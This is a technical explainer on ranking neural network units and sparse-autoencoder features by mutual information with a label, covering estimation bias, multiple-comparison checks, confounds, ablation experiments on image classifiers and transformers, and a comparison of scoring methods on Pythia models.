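# Mutual-information feature selection over neural activations, and when it misleads about what a feature encodes

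## How mutual information scores a unit against a label

Mutual-information feature selection ranks variables by how much information each one provides about a category. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks use it to look for the part of a network that represents some property, such as the language of a text or the sentiment of a review. They score every part against the property, sort the scores, and name the top parts after the property. The score is a well-understood quantity from information theory, but the names can be wrong even when every score is correct.

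A neural network passes its input through a series of layers made up of neurons. Each neuron computes one number, its activation, from the numbers in the previous layer. A language model repeats this for every token (a word or piece of a word). Some neurons respond almost exclusively to one recognisable property of the input, but many respond to several. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found single neurons in the early layers of language models that activate on many unrelated word sequences. Their explanation is that a network has more properties to represent than it has neurons, so properties have to share neurons.

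A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to undo the sharing. It is trained to reconstruct one layer's activations on each token as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, with the rest at zero. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, trained an SAE on the language model Llama 3.1-8B. This SAE turns the 4,096 numbers for each token into 65,536 features, of which 256 are active at a time. A "unit" can be a neuron or an SAE feature, because both are scored the same way.

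A label is the category of an example, such as "French" or "English" for a text. A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, trained to predict the label from a model's activations. A probe can combine thousands of units, whereas mutual information (MI), as used here, scores them one at a time.

Mutual-information feature selection predates its use on units inside trained networks. Battiti (1994), in *Using Mutual Information for Selecting Features in Supervised Neural Net Learning*, proposed it for choosing a neural classifier's inputs before training, with a penalty on inputs that duplicate one another, to keep the classifier small while still predicting well. Battiti didn't need to ask what an input meant, because the developer already knew what it measured. Researchers studying a trained network don't know in advance what a unit encodes, and they use the score to find out.

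### The procedure

The researcher starts with labelled examples, say 200 texts, half of them positive reviews and half negative, then runs each text through the network and records every unit's activations. In a language model, each unit produces one activation per token, so the researcher reduces these to one value per text, for instance by averaging. The researcher then estimates the mutual information between each unit's 200 values and the 200 labels, ranks the units by these estimates, and calls the top ones "sentiment units" or something similar.

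Other scores can replace MI in this sequence. Gurnee and colleagues list two other common ways to rank neurons, by the absolute difference between a neuron's average activations in the two classes or by the size of its coefficient in a trained probe.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. If Y is the label and P(y) the share of examples in class y, the entropy of the label in bits is

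H(Y) = −Σ P(y) log₂ P(y).

Two equally common classes give 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and ten equally common classes give about 3.32. Now let Z be a unit's activation. Once an observer knows Z, some uncertainty about the label usually remains. Its average over all values of Z is the conditional entropy H(Y|Z), and MI is the difference:

I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z).

Mutual information (MI) is zero exactly when the activation and the label are independent, and it cannot exceed the label's entropy, H(Y). It is also symmetric, so the activation carries as much information about the label as the label does about the activation.

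Battiti valued two further properties of MI that also matter for neural units. Rescaling an activation doesn't change its MI, which is useful when units have very different ranges. MI also detects dependence of any shape. Suppose one class has middling activations and the other has activations that are either very low or very high. If the two averages are equal, the unit scores zero in a ranking by average difference, even though its MI is large.

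A unit-by-unit search can miss a label that depends on a combination of units. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) gives the example of two binary neurons and a label that is positive whenever exactly one of them fires. Each neuron alone can have zero MI with the label, even though the pair determines it completely.

The formula becomes very simple if the researcher records only whether a unit fires, meaning whether its activation exceeds some threshold. Let p₁ and p₂ be the unit's firing rates in two equally common classes and m their mean. With H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p), the entropy of a yes-or-no event of probability p, Morise gives the closed form

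I(Z;Y) = H_b(m) − ½H_b(p₁) − ½H_b(p₂).

Two firing rates are therefore enough to calculate the score by hand. The score is also the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the distributions of the unit's activity in the two classes. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap.

### Splitting the score by class

MI is an average over classes, and sometimes the parts are more useful than the average. The tool for taking it apart is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution P departs from a reference distribution Q:

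D(P‖Q) = Σ P(z) log₂ [P(z)/Q(z)].

The specific information of a unit for class y is the divergence between its activation distribution within that class and its distribution over all classes. Amjad and colleagues write MI as the average of these, weighted by how common each class is:

I(Z;Y) = Σ P(y) D(P(Z|y) ‖ P(Z)).

They then propose using the largest specific information over all classes as a separate score, which they call KL selectivity, because they argue that MI undervalues a unit that picks out one class among many. With ten equally common classes, a unit that fires on every example of one class and on nothing else has an MI of 0.47 bits and a KL selectivity of 3.32 bits. A unit that fires on every example of five classes and on nothing else scores 1 bit on both measures. The two measures therefore rank these units in opposite orders.

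KL selectivity is never smaller than MI, since a maximum is never smaller than an average. The five-class unit is a counterexample to Amjad and colleagues' claim that the two are equal only when both are zero.

Another way to get a profile by class is to replace the label with one yes-or-no label per class ("cat or not", "dog or not") and compute MI for each. *Rare Events, Real Signals* (2026) does this for every neuron in a spiking network, whose neurons emit discrete pulses.

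### A rare, precise unit against a common, loose one

Consider two units and a set of texts, half positive and half negative. One unit fires on 10% of the positive texts and none of the negative ones. The other fires on 70% of the positive texts and 40% of the negative ones.

| | Rare, precise unit | Common, loose unit |
|---|---|---|
| Firing rate on positives | 10% | 70% |
| Firing rate on negatives | 0% | 40% |
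| Share of its firings that are on positives | 100% | 64% |
| Specific information, positive class | 0.030 bits | 0.068 bits |
| Specific information, negative class | 0.074 bits | 0.065 bits |
| KL selectivity | 0.074 bits | 0.068 bits |
| Mutual information | 0.052 bits | 0.067 bits |

The precise unit is never wrong when it fires, but it ranks lower on MI than the loose unit because MI averages over all texts. The precise unit fires on 5% of texts, where it removes the whole bit of uncertainty about the label. On the other 95% it is silent, which leaves 0.998 bits. The loose unit removes a little uncertainty from every text. No unit that fires on 5% of texts can score above 0.052 bits, however accurate it is, so ranking by MI favors units that are active often.

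Ranking the loose unit above the precise one is reasonable for predicting labels, because a classifier that answers "positive" whenever the loose unit fires is right 65% of the time, compared with 55% for the precise unit. But someone looking for the unit that stands for positive sentiment would probably want to see the precise one first.

MI also doesn't show which class a unit fires on more often. If the loose unit's firing rates were swapped, so that it fired on 40% of positives and 70% of negatives, its MI would still be 0.067. A researcher who named the swapped unit a "positive sentiment unit" because it topped the ranking would have the name backwards. KL selectivity doesn't fix this, because the precise unit's specific information is largest for the negative class, on which it never fires. Printing the firing rates next to the score makes the direction clear.

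### Estimating the score from a sample

These figures assume known probabilities. In practice, a researcher has to estimate mutual information from a real-valued activation on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, usually in one of two ways.

Binning divides the range of activations into intervals and counts how many examples of each class fall into each. Battiti used ten equal intervals. Amjad and colleagues used only two, with the cut at zero for neurons whose activations cannot be negative, and found that finer bins hardly changed the ranking of the neurons. The MI estimate itself is more sensitive to bin size than the ranking is. *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets* (Ross, 2014) showed that small bins overestimate MI and large bins underestimate it. If every example has its own bin, the estimate equals the full entropy of the label, and if a single bin holds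 them all, the estimate is zero. The best size depends on the shape of the data. For two artificial data sets of 10,000 points each, Ross found that the best bin held about 100 points in one and about 600 in the other.

Ross's alternative does without bins. For each example, find its k-th nearest neighbour among examples of the same class, with k a small number such as 3, and note the distance. Then count how many examples of any class lie within that distance, and call the count M. The example contributes

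ψ(N) − ψ(N_y) + ψ(k) − ψ(M),

where N is the number of examples, N_y the number in this example's class, and ψ the digamma function, which is close to a natural logarithm except for small numbers. The estimate is the average of these contributions. If the classes lie far apart, the neighbours all belong to the same class, M equals k, and the contribution is about log(N/N_y), the full uncertainty about that label. If the classes are thoroughly mixed, M grows until the terms roughly cancel.

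Most people encounter this estimator through *mutual_info_classif* in the Python library scikit-learn. The function returns scores in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and replaces negative estimates with zero. It also adds a little random noise to continuous values to break ties, and an SAE feature has many ties because it is exactly zero on most tokens. By default, the function treats dense arrays as continuous and sparse arrays as discrete, so the same activations can get different scores depending on how they are stored. According to the documentation, treating a continuous variable as discrete, or the reverse, usually gives incorrect results.

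Small samples push binned estimates upward. Even if activation and label are independent, the counts in a finite table depart from independence by chance, and every departure raises the estimate. Battiti tested this on an artificial problem with two classes and ten bins. The estimate for one variable was 0.800 from 10 samples, 0.513 from 100 and 0.468 from 10,000. For independent variables, the average excess is about (K_z − 1)(K_y − 1)/2N nats, where K_z is the number of bins, K_y the number of classes and N the number of samples. Battiti's version of the formula lacks a term and gives zero bias for a binary unit with two classes. The correct bias for such a unit at 200 examples is 0.0036 bits, and using ten bins raises it to about 0.032 bits.

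Battiti noted that the bias is about the same for every variable with the same number of bins, so it leaves the ranking mostly intact. This is true of the average bias, but individual estimates scatter around that average, and the scatter becomes a serious problem when the search covers many units.

### Searching tens of thousands of units

Suppose a researcher scores 65,536 binary units on 200 texts, 100 from each class. Suppose also that the units are unrelated to the label, independent of one another, and each active on a substantial fraction of the texts. The estimated MI of each unit in bits, multiplied by 2N ln 2 (277 for N = 200 texts), then approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. A variable with that distribution exceeds 18.7 about once in 65,536 draws, so about one of these units should score above 18.7/277 = 0.067 bits by chance.

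One meaningless unit should reach about 0.067 bits by chance. If the researcher repeated the search many times, the highest score among meaningless units would average closer to 0.071 bits, which is the true score of the common, loose unit in the table. About ten meaningless units should score above the rare, precise unit's 0.052 bits.

The approximation understates how often units that seldom fire score high by chance, and most SAE features seldom fire. If each of the 65,536 units fired on exactly ten of the 200 texts, chosen at random, about 50 of them would fire only on positive texts. On this sample they would be indistinguishable from the precise unit. Real units also overlap, so the effective number of independent tries is smaller than the number of units. The best remedy is more data, because the noise is inversely proportional to the number of texts. With 2,000 texts, the luckiest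 of the commonly firing units reaches only about 0.007 bits.

Shuffling the labels measures how high the best score gets by chance. The researcher keeps the activations fixed, randomly reassigns the labels, rescores every unit and records the highest score. After a few hundred repetitions, these maxima show the top scores to expect from searching this many units when none is related to the label. A unit is worth examining if its score on the real labels beats, say, 95% of them. The method needs no chi-squared formula, and it preserves the units' actual overlaps and firing rates.

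The other standard check uses held-out data. The researcher ranks units on some of the examples, then rescores the top units on the rest, where high scores due to chance do not carry over. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) split 1,600 factual statements in half, ranking SAE features on one half and testing the effect of removing them on the other.

A third approach adds decoy features to the search. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, took the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE features in a small language model and built a "knockoff" for each, a synthetic variable that preserves the features' correlations but has no link to the label beyond what the real features already carry. A classifier for review sentiment then selected from the real features and their knockoffs. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries, 129 features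 passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlation, but this goes too far, because a feature can also fail if it duplicates one that passed or if 4,096 sentences were too few to detect a weak link.

All these checks address chance, and a score can pass them without reflecting anything the network learned. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and, without correcting for the number of tests, found regions that "predicted" emotion. The paper repeats the exercise on BERT, a language model, with random weights. On 300 film-review sentences, an uncorrected search found components that correlated significantly with sentiment, which a standard correction would remove. But a probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance, because a random network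 still maps different words to different activations. Shuffling the labels does not catch such cases, but comparing the result with that of a randomised network does.

Probes also need a stricter kind of shuffling, because a probe with enough capacity can succeed by memorising words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes a control task that addresses this by assigning each word type a random label. A probe that does nearly as well on these labels as on the real ones gets its accuracy largely from memorising words.

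### Three senses of "encodes"

When a unit passes these checks, researchers tend to write that it "encodes" the label. This can mean at least three things: the activation predicts the label, the unit responds to the property the label marks, or the model uses the unit for that property.

MI measures only how well a unit predicts a label. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, sort the scientific uses of "representation" into three levels: states that carry information, states whose information is useful or in a usable format, and states that the system actually uses. A high MI score shows only that a unit represents the label at the first level, in the same sense that a person's heart rate represents their excitement. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that a system can have high MI with a variable while none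 of its states represents that variable.

Information alone also doesn't determine what a state represents. Baker and colleagues describe a cell in the visual cortex whose activity correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, and a patch of texture. If carrying information were enough for representation, the cell would represent all three. The same ambiguity affects any unit whose label is correlated with a confounding property.

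Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, argues that predictive success cannot show whether a score depends only on the property of interest or also on a confound. Let T be the property and N the confound, each either 0 or 1. The scores T and T + ½N both separate the two classes of T perfectly, so both have the highest possible MI with T. But if N changes while T stays fixed, only T + ½N changes.

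Klein then measured how much this matters for trained probes on two language models. The training texts were restaurant reviews in which good service and good food mostly went together. On Qwen2.5-7B, Klein examined the service probes that were statistically as accurate as the best one. Rewriting a review to change only the opinion of the food moved their service scores by 54% to 83% of the gap between good and bad service. Training on reviews in which food and service were uncorrelated removed much of the effect. Klein did not test single units, but the argument about T and N applies to any number a researcher reads off a network.

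An unrepresentative set of negative examples can hide the same problem. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identified the titles of scientific papers almost perfectly in their test data. When they counted its activations on ordinary text, less than half were on paper titles. The rest were on section titles, which were too rare in the random sample to affect the score.

Correlations between activations and labels cannot show whether the model uses the unit, because that depends on what happens when the unit changes. The usual test is ablation, which replaces the activation with zero or its mean and checks whether the output differs. Tiwari and colleagues took a probe that predicts whether a statement is true and found the SAE features most aligned with it. Separately, they ranked features by how strongly the model's own True-or-False answer depended on them. The top 16 features in each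 ranking had two in common. Removing features that ranked high in both flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%.

*Representation in large language models* (2025) sets out criteria that Harding proposed in 2023, under which a representation must carry information about a property, the system must use that information for its task, and the representation must be capable of being wrong. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same criteria to neural networks. MI does not test the third criterion, because a unit that fires on exactly the wrong class scores as high as one that fires on exactly the right class.

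## Image classifiers: removing the most informative neurons

Ablation can also test whether mutual information (MI) with the label identifies the neurons a network relies on. If it does, removing high-scoring neurons should do more damage than removing low-scoring ones. In 2018 two groups tried this on image classifiers and reached seemingly opposite conclusions. Their networks were small, but the disagreement exposed two problems that affect any ranking of units: neurons in different layers do different jobs, and neurons carry overlapping information.

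### Class selectivity and damage

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, trained three networks: a fully connected one with two hidden layers on MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional one on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object), and a 50-layer one on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. A unit in a convolutional network is a feature map, the output of one filter at every position in the image, which they averaged into a single number. They gave each unit a class selectivity index,

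(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the unit's average activation on the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its average over all other classes. The index is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. They then set units to zero one at a time and recorded how much the network's loss, its error measure, rose on test images.

On MNIST, a unit's selectivity hardly predicted how much damage removing it did, with a rank correlation of 0.095. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing highly selective feature maps did no more harm than removing unselective ones.

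Selectivity and MI can rank units in opposite orders. With ten equally common classes, a unit that fires for exactly five of them has more MI than a unit that fires for only one, but its selectivity is lower (0.38 compared with 1). Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated the experiments with MI. They found some relationship between MI and damage in the earliest and latest layers of the CIFAR-10 network, but overall MI was also a poor predictor of damage. They suggested that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explanations based on such units might mislead.

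Removing units can damage a network's detection of one class while leaving its overall accuracy steady. Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation*, describe a reply to Morcos by Zhou and colleagues, who removed the ten units most informative about one class from a layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier. The probability of detecting that class fell by more than 40% on average, but overall accuracy held steady because detection of other classes sometimes improved. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, report that the class that suffered was not always the one the unit was selective for. So a researcher who names a unit after the class it is selective for can be wrong about which class depends on it.

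### Removing neurons in order of their score

Amjad, Liu and Geiger trained fully connected networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format as MNIST. They trained each kind of network 35 to 50 times, each from a different random start, and recorded one bit per neuron for whether it fired. From these bits they computed each neuron's MI with the class and its KL selectivity.

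Amjad and colleagues also removed neurons cumulatively rather than one at a time, because most networks have far more neurons than they need, and removing one often has no effect even if its function is important. They ranked the neurons by a score, set the lowest-ranked ones to zero, measured the test error, and continued up the ranking. They then did the same from the top down and compared both error curves with the curve for removal in random order.

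When all the neurons of an MNIST network were ranked together, MI was a misleading guide to their importance, since removing low-MI neurons hurt performance more than removing random ones. The gap was mild in networks trained with a penalty on large weights, and severe in those trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. These results agreed with those of Morcos and colleagues.

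When they ranked each layer separately, the result reversed. In networks of ReLU neurons, which output zero for any negative input, removing high-MI neurons generally did more damage than removing random ones, and removing low-MI neurons did less. The effect was especially clear in one hidden layer of a CIFAR-10 network, where about 70 neurons carried information about the class. Removing them left the network unable to classify at all, while removing every other neuron in the layer changed almost nothing.

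Amjad and colleagues identify the reversal as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend holds within every group but disappears or reverses when the groups are pooled. Suppose three first-layer neurons have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 bits of MI, and removing them individually lowers accuracy by 5, 6 and 7 points. Three second-layer neurons have 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 bits, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1, 2 and 3 points. Within each layer, removing a neuron with more MI lowers accuracy more, but across all six neurons the rank correlation between MI and accuracy loss is −0.54.

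In the trained networks, too, neurons in deeper layers had higher MI, and removing them did less harm. First-layer neurons detect general features such as strokes and edges, which provide little information about the class until later neurons combine them. Ranking the whole network by MI puts these first-layer neurons at the bottom, so pruning from the bottom removes the inputs that all the high-scoring neurons depend on.

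### How far this answers Morcos

Simpson's paradox explains Amjad and colleagues' own results well, but it only partly explains the earlier results from Morcos and colleagues, who had also computed the correlation between selectivity and damage one layer at a time. In their CIFAR-10 network, the early layers produced most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. Combining data from different layers cannot explain a negative correlation within a single layer.

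The experiments differed in other ways that could matter. Morcos and colleagues removed single units when they tested selectivity, whereas Amjad and colleagues removed many. The convolutional networks in the earlier study also used batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales each unit's activations. Morcos and colleagues found that it makes units less selective and raises their MI, spreading information about each class over more of them. When Amjad and colleagues used batch normalisation with dropout, the link between a neuron's score and its importance largely vanished, even within layers. They suspected that batch normalisation makes neurons more redundant. The link was also very weak in networks of sigmoid neurons, whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead of switching on at zero.

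The within-layer result therefore covers simple ReLU networks, with an exception even there. In the second layer of a FashionMNIST network, removing the neurons with the lowest KL selectivity hurt performance more than removing random ones. Amjad and colleagues describe a weakness that may explain this. If one class is very easy to recognise, every neuron's highest specific information may be for that class, and the ranking then ignores how well the neurons separate the other classes.

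### Copies and combinations

A neuron's own MI score doesn't account for the information in other neurons, as two of Amjad and colleagues' counterexamples show. In one, two neurons with identical outputs can both have high MI, although the network needs only one of them. In the other, the label is the exclusive-or of two neurons, positive when exactly one of them fires, and each neuron alone scores zero even though the two together determine the label.

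Both cases can occur in one small ReLU network. Its input is two fair coin tosses, and the label is positive when exactly one coin lands heads. In the first layer, neuron A fires if the first coin is heads, and neuron B fires if the second is. In the next layer, P fires when only A fires, and Q fires when only B fires. In the last layer, the identical neurons C and D fire whenever P or Q does. The network outputs "positive" if C or D fires, and its output is always correct.

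| Neuron removed | Layer | MI with the label | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1 | 0 bits | 50% |
| P or Q | 2 | 0.31 bits | 75% |
| C or D | 3 | 1 bit | 100% |

MI ranks the neurons in exactly the reverse order of how much the network depends on them. The scores and accuracies are all correct, with no sampling error or confound.

The table also shows why scores from different layers are not comparable. Every layer holds the full 1 bit about the label, since later layers get all their information from earlier ones and cannot add to it. But the information is distributed differently across the neurons in each layer. In the first layer, it exists only in the combination of A and B (synergy). In the last layer, each neuron has all of it (redundancy). A single neuron's score therefore rises from 0 to 1 bit while the layer's total stays the same.

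A neuron that carries redundant information may still be necessary. If the network answered "positive" only when C and D both fired, removing either would stop it from ever giving that answer. Amjad and colleagues claim that one of two identical neurons could replace the other if the outgoing weights were adjusted. Ablation normally leaves those weights unchanged, so it tests the network as it stands.

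### Scores that take other neurons into account

One remedy is conditional mutual information, the information a neuron adds once another neuron's activity is known. The chain rule, which Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, use as their starting point, splits the joint information of two neurons into a plain and a conditional part:

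I(Z₁,Z₂;Y) = I(Z₁;Y) + I(Z₂;Y|Z₁).

Neuron D adds 0 bits given C, which it copies, and neuron B adds 1 bit given A. Both results are desirable, but they depend on the order in which neurons are scored. Whichever copy comes first receives the full score. A search that adds one neuron at a time also has no basis for starting with A, because A scores zero on its own. The method needs a lot of data, too. Ten one-bit neurons have 1,024 possible joint patterns, so 200 examples leave at least 824 of them unobserved.

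Minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), which Hanchuan Peng and Chris Ding introduced in 2003, needs only pairs. It builds a list one neuron at a time, and at each step adds the neuron with the highest value of

I(Z;Y) − (average of I(Z;Z′) over the neurons Z′ already on the list).

Once C is on the list, D scores 1 − 1 = 0, so the list does not fill up with copies. The method needs little computation because it ignores larger combinations, and A and B still look like noise. The penalty also covers overlap that has nothing to do with the label. A neuron that fires half the time and has 0.3 bits of MI with the label scores 0.3 − 1 = −0.7 if its exact copy is the only neuron on the list, which is lower than the score of a pure-noise neuron. This is reasonable for choosing a compact set of predictors, but a search for every neuron that carries the label would miss some that the network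 may well be using.

Partial information decomposition (PID) aims to separate all the cases. It divides the information that two neurons have about a label into a redundant part R, a unique part for each neuron, U₁ and U₂, and a synergistic part S:

I(Z₁;Y) = R + U₁

I(Z₂;Y) = R + U₂

I(Z₁,Z₂;Y) = R + U₁ + U₂ + S.

R is 1 bit for the copies C and D, S is 1 bit for A and B, and the other parts are zero in both cases. In general, there are three equations for four unknowns, so the researcher has to define one of the parts separately. A common, simple choice is to set R to the smaller of the two neurons' MI scores, but R can then be positive when there is no redundancy. Suppose the label is the full result of both tosses, with four classes. A and B then each carry 1 bit, about different coins, yet this definition gives an R of 1 bit. Riedl and Rosas note that alternative definitions rest on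 requirements that partly contradict one another, and that none is best for every purpose.

The number of parts in a PID grows so fast with the number of variables that Riedl and Rosas call the full decomposition intractable for six or more. Researchers instead analyze pairs of variables, of which there are about 2.1 billion for 65,536 sparse-autoencoder features, or use summaries such as the O-information, which measures only the balance between redundancy and synergy.

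Amjad and colleagues proposed their ablation curves as a substitute that takes less computation. In one CIFAR-10 layer, 100 high-scoring neurons were enough to preserve the network's accuracy, but they had to remove about 250 to destroy it, which suggests a lot of redundancy. In the first layer of the same network, the ranking made little difference and individual scores were low, which they interpreted as synergy. *Higher-Order Mutual Information Reveals Synergistic Sub-Networks for Multi-Neuron Importance*, which used the O-information, found the reverse, with mostly redundancy in the first layer and synergy in the last. Networks may differ in this respect, but the ablation curves are better treated as a source of hypotheses, as Amjad and colleagues describe them.

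In *Task Relevance Is Not Local Replaceability*, Safaai, Landau and colleagues (2026) directly measured whether other units can stand in for a missing one. They removed 2,720 feature maps, one at a time, from three kinds of convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR with 100 classes, and replaced each one with a linear prediction from eight other feature maps in the same layer. Where the removal had done noticeable damage, the substitute helped in 84% of cases and typically undid about two thirds of the damage.

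Safaai and colleagues also compared ways of choosing which feature maps to prune. Pruning based on how strongly a feature map responds to its input and how much it overlaps with its neighbours preserved 6.6 to 10.1 percentage points more accuracy, depending on the network, than pruning based on information about the task. Overlap seems to contribute less to this advantage than response strength. Among pairs of feature maps matched for response strength, removing the one with more overlap did less damage only 55% of the time. In one of the three networks, pruning the feature maps with the smallest weights worked best.

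### Training networks to be more or less selective

No matter how neurons are ranked, ablation shows what happens when a trained network loses one, but it cannot show whether the network had to develop such neurons. Leavitt and Morcos tested whether networks need them by adding a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalised the average class selectivity of the units outside the output layer. They trained 20 networks at each setting.

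Their main network was ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network, trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. Without a penalty on selectivity, it reached an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.57%. A moderate penalty cut selectivity to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as without the penalty, and it clearly fell only when selectivity dropped below about 0.10. On CIFAR-10, a similar network lost only about 2 percentage points of accuracy when its selectivity was close to zero.

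Rewarding selectivity did harm at every strength they tried. On Tiny ImageNet, the strongest reward brought accuracy down to about 25%.

The penalty might only move selectivity from single units to weighted combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective combinations and found that these had become less selective too. Selective units may still help at some stage of normal training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) describes a burst of selectivity in early and intermediate layers during the first few epochs (passes through the training data). Removing the selective neurons during this period does much more damage than removing them later.

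These experiments show that image classifiers can do without class-selective units. This result doesn't extend to units with high MI, because a unit that responds to half the classes has low selectivity but high MI. Training a network directly for or against MI would test whether classifiers need high-MI units.

### The same problems in transformers

Since 2025, researchers have run related ablations on transformers, the architecture of most language models. They mostly choose neurons by criteria other than MI, so the results are more relevant to the problems of layers and overlap than to the MI score.

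The effect of removing a neuron still depends on its depth. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compares neurons that recur across separately trained copies of a small language model with neurons that do not. Removing the recurring neurons did more damage, and the effect was largest in the first layer. A ranking that favours early layers would therefore do well in a removal test for reasons unrelated to what it measures.

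To rule out depth as the reason for an effect, the control group needs the same number of neurons from each layer. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses such a control. The researchers removed 2,672 neurons of the language model Pythia-160M that had close counterparts in GPT-2, and compared the result with removing five random sets that had the same number of neurons in each layer. Removing the neurons with counterparts made the model's predictions sharply worse.

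In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied PID to attention heads, which move information between tokens. They measured how much information pairs of heads jointly carry about their own later activity, rather than about a label. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of heads lowered mathematics scores more than adding it to random heads, and adding it to redundant heads lowered them least. This fits the idea that redundancy protects a network. But the synergistic heads were concentrated in the middle layers and the redundant ones in the early and late layers, so the experiment also compared layers.

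Overlap also appears in language models. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) selects 53 to 92 neurons that help tell machine-written text from human writing. Replacing them with their average values barely affected a probe that read all 9,216 neurons, because thousands of others carried related information. The largest drop was about 1 percentage point, for text from one generator.

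Removing neurons can even improve a model's performance on the property they seem to represent. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), researchers removed neurons that were selective for a word's role in a sentence, then fine-tuned the model. Removing "time" neurons made the model worse at identifying expressions of time, but removing "agent" neurons made a medium-sized model 14.4% better at identifying who performed an action. The model may have reorganised during fine-tuning, so this improvement does not show that the "agent" neurons were harmful in the original model.

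The results of removing units in groups to tell redundancy from synergy are easy to misread. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) covers Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. Removing two features of the same biological pathway had 0.74 times the effect expected from removing each separately, and for three features the ratio was 0.59. The paper presents this as evidence of redundancy and of a complete absence of synergy.

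The coin network shows why that inference is unsafe. Removing either A or B lowers accuracy by 50 points, and removing both also lowers it by only 50, half the sum of the separate effects, even though A and B are purely synergistic. Removing either C or D alone doesn't change accuracy, but removing both lowers it by 50 points, even though C and D are purely redundant. A joint effect smaller than the sum of the separate effects can therefore come from neurons that work only in combination, and a larger one can come from neurons that can substitute for each other.

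## Pythia language models: mutual information against simpler scores

Removing units tests whether a network depends on them. A researcher who only wants units that predict a label can more easily train a classifier on the top-ranked units and test it on new examples. Gurnee and colleagues did this for mutual information (MI) and several simpler scores on seven Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on the same text in the same order. MI did no better than the difference between two averages, which took about a hundredth of the time to compute. But the design of the experiment gave MI little chance to do better.

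### The comparison

The units were the neurons in the models' MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, which process each token separately. The smallest model has 12,288 of these neurons and the largest 524,288. The labels were more than 100 yes-or-no properties, such as whether a text is in French, a word is a verb, a token belongs to the numerator of a formula, or a named person is a politician.

For each property, Gurnee and colleagues trained sparse probes, which use at most k neurons. Trying every possible set is infeasible, since there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose eight neurons from a layer of 16,384. Most of their methods therefore score the neurons, keep the k with the highest scores and train a logistic regression on those.

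Mean difference is a neuron's average activation on positive examples minus its average on negative ones. The F-statistic compares the variation between the class averages with the variation inside each class. The MI scores come from Ross's nearest-neighbour estimator. L1-regularised regression trains one probe on all the candidate neurons, with a penalty that pushes most coefficients to zero. It then ranks the neurons by coefficient size. Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best set of k neurons, using a solver that can prove no better set exists.

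They measured each probe's precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, and its recall, the share of positive examples to which it answers "yes". F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table gives F1 on new examples, averaged over models and properties, using the best layer for each.

| Method | F1, 1 neuron | F1, 4 neurons | F1, 8 neurons | Runtime (seconds) |
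|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.573 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.26 |
| Mean difference | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.29 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.30 |
| L1-regularised regression | 0.818 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

With one neuron, MI and mean difference are practically tied. With eight, MI comes last among the methods that use the labels, 0.020 behind L1-regularised regression. Overlap between neurons probably explains much of this, since the top eight by MI can include near-copies of one another. The L1 regression fits all the neurons together, so it tends to give little weight to a neuron whose information another already supplies.

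Optimal sparse probing also scored lower than L1 regression at eight neurons, despite its optimality guarantee. Gurnee and colleagues let it choose from only 50 neurons and stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached. The guarantee also applies only to the solver's training objective, not to F1 on new examples.

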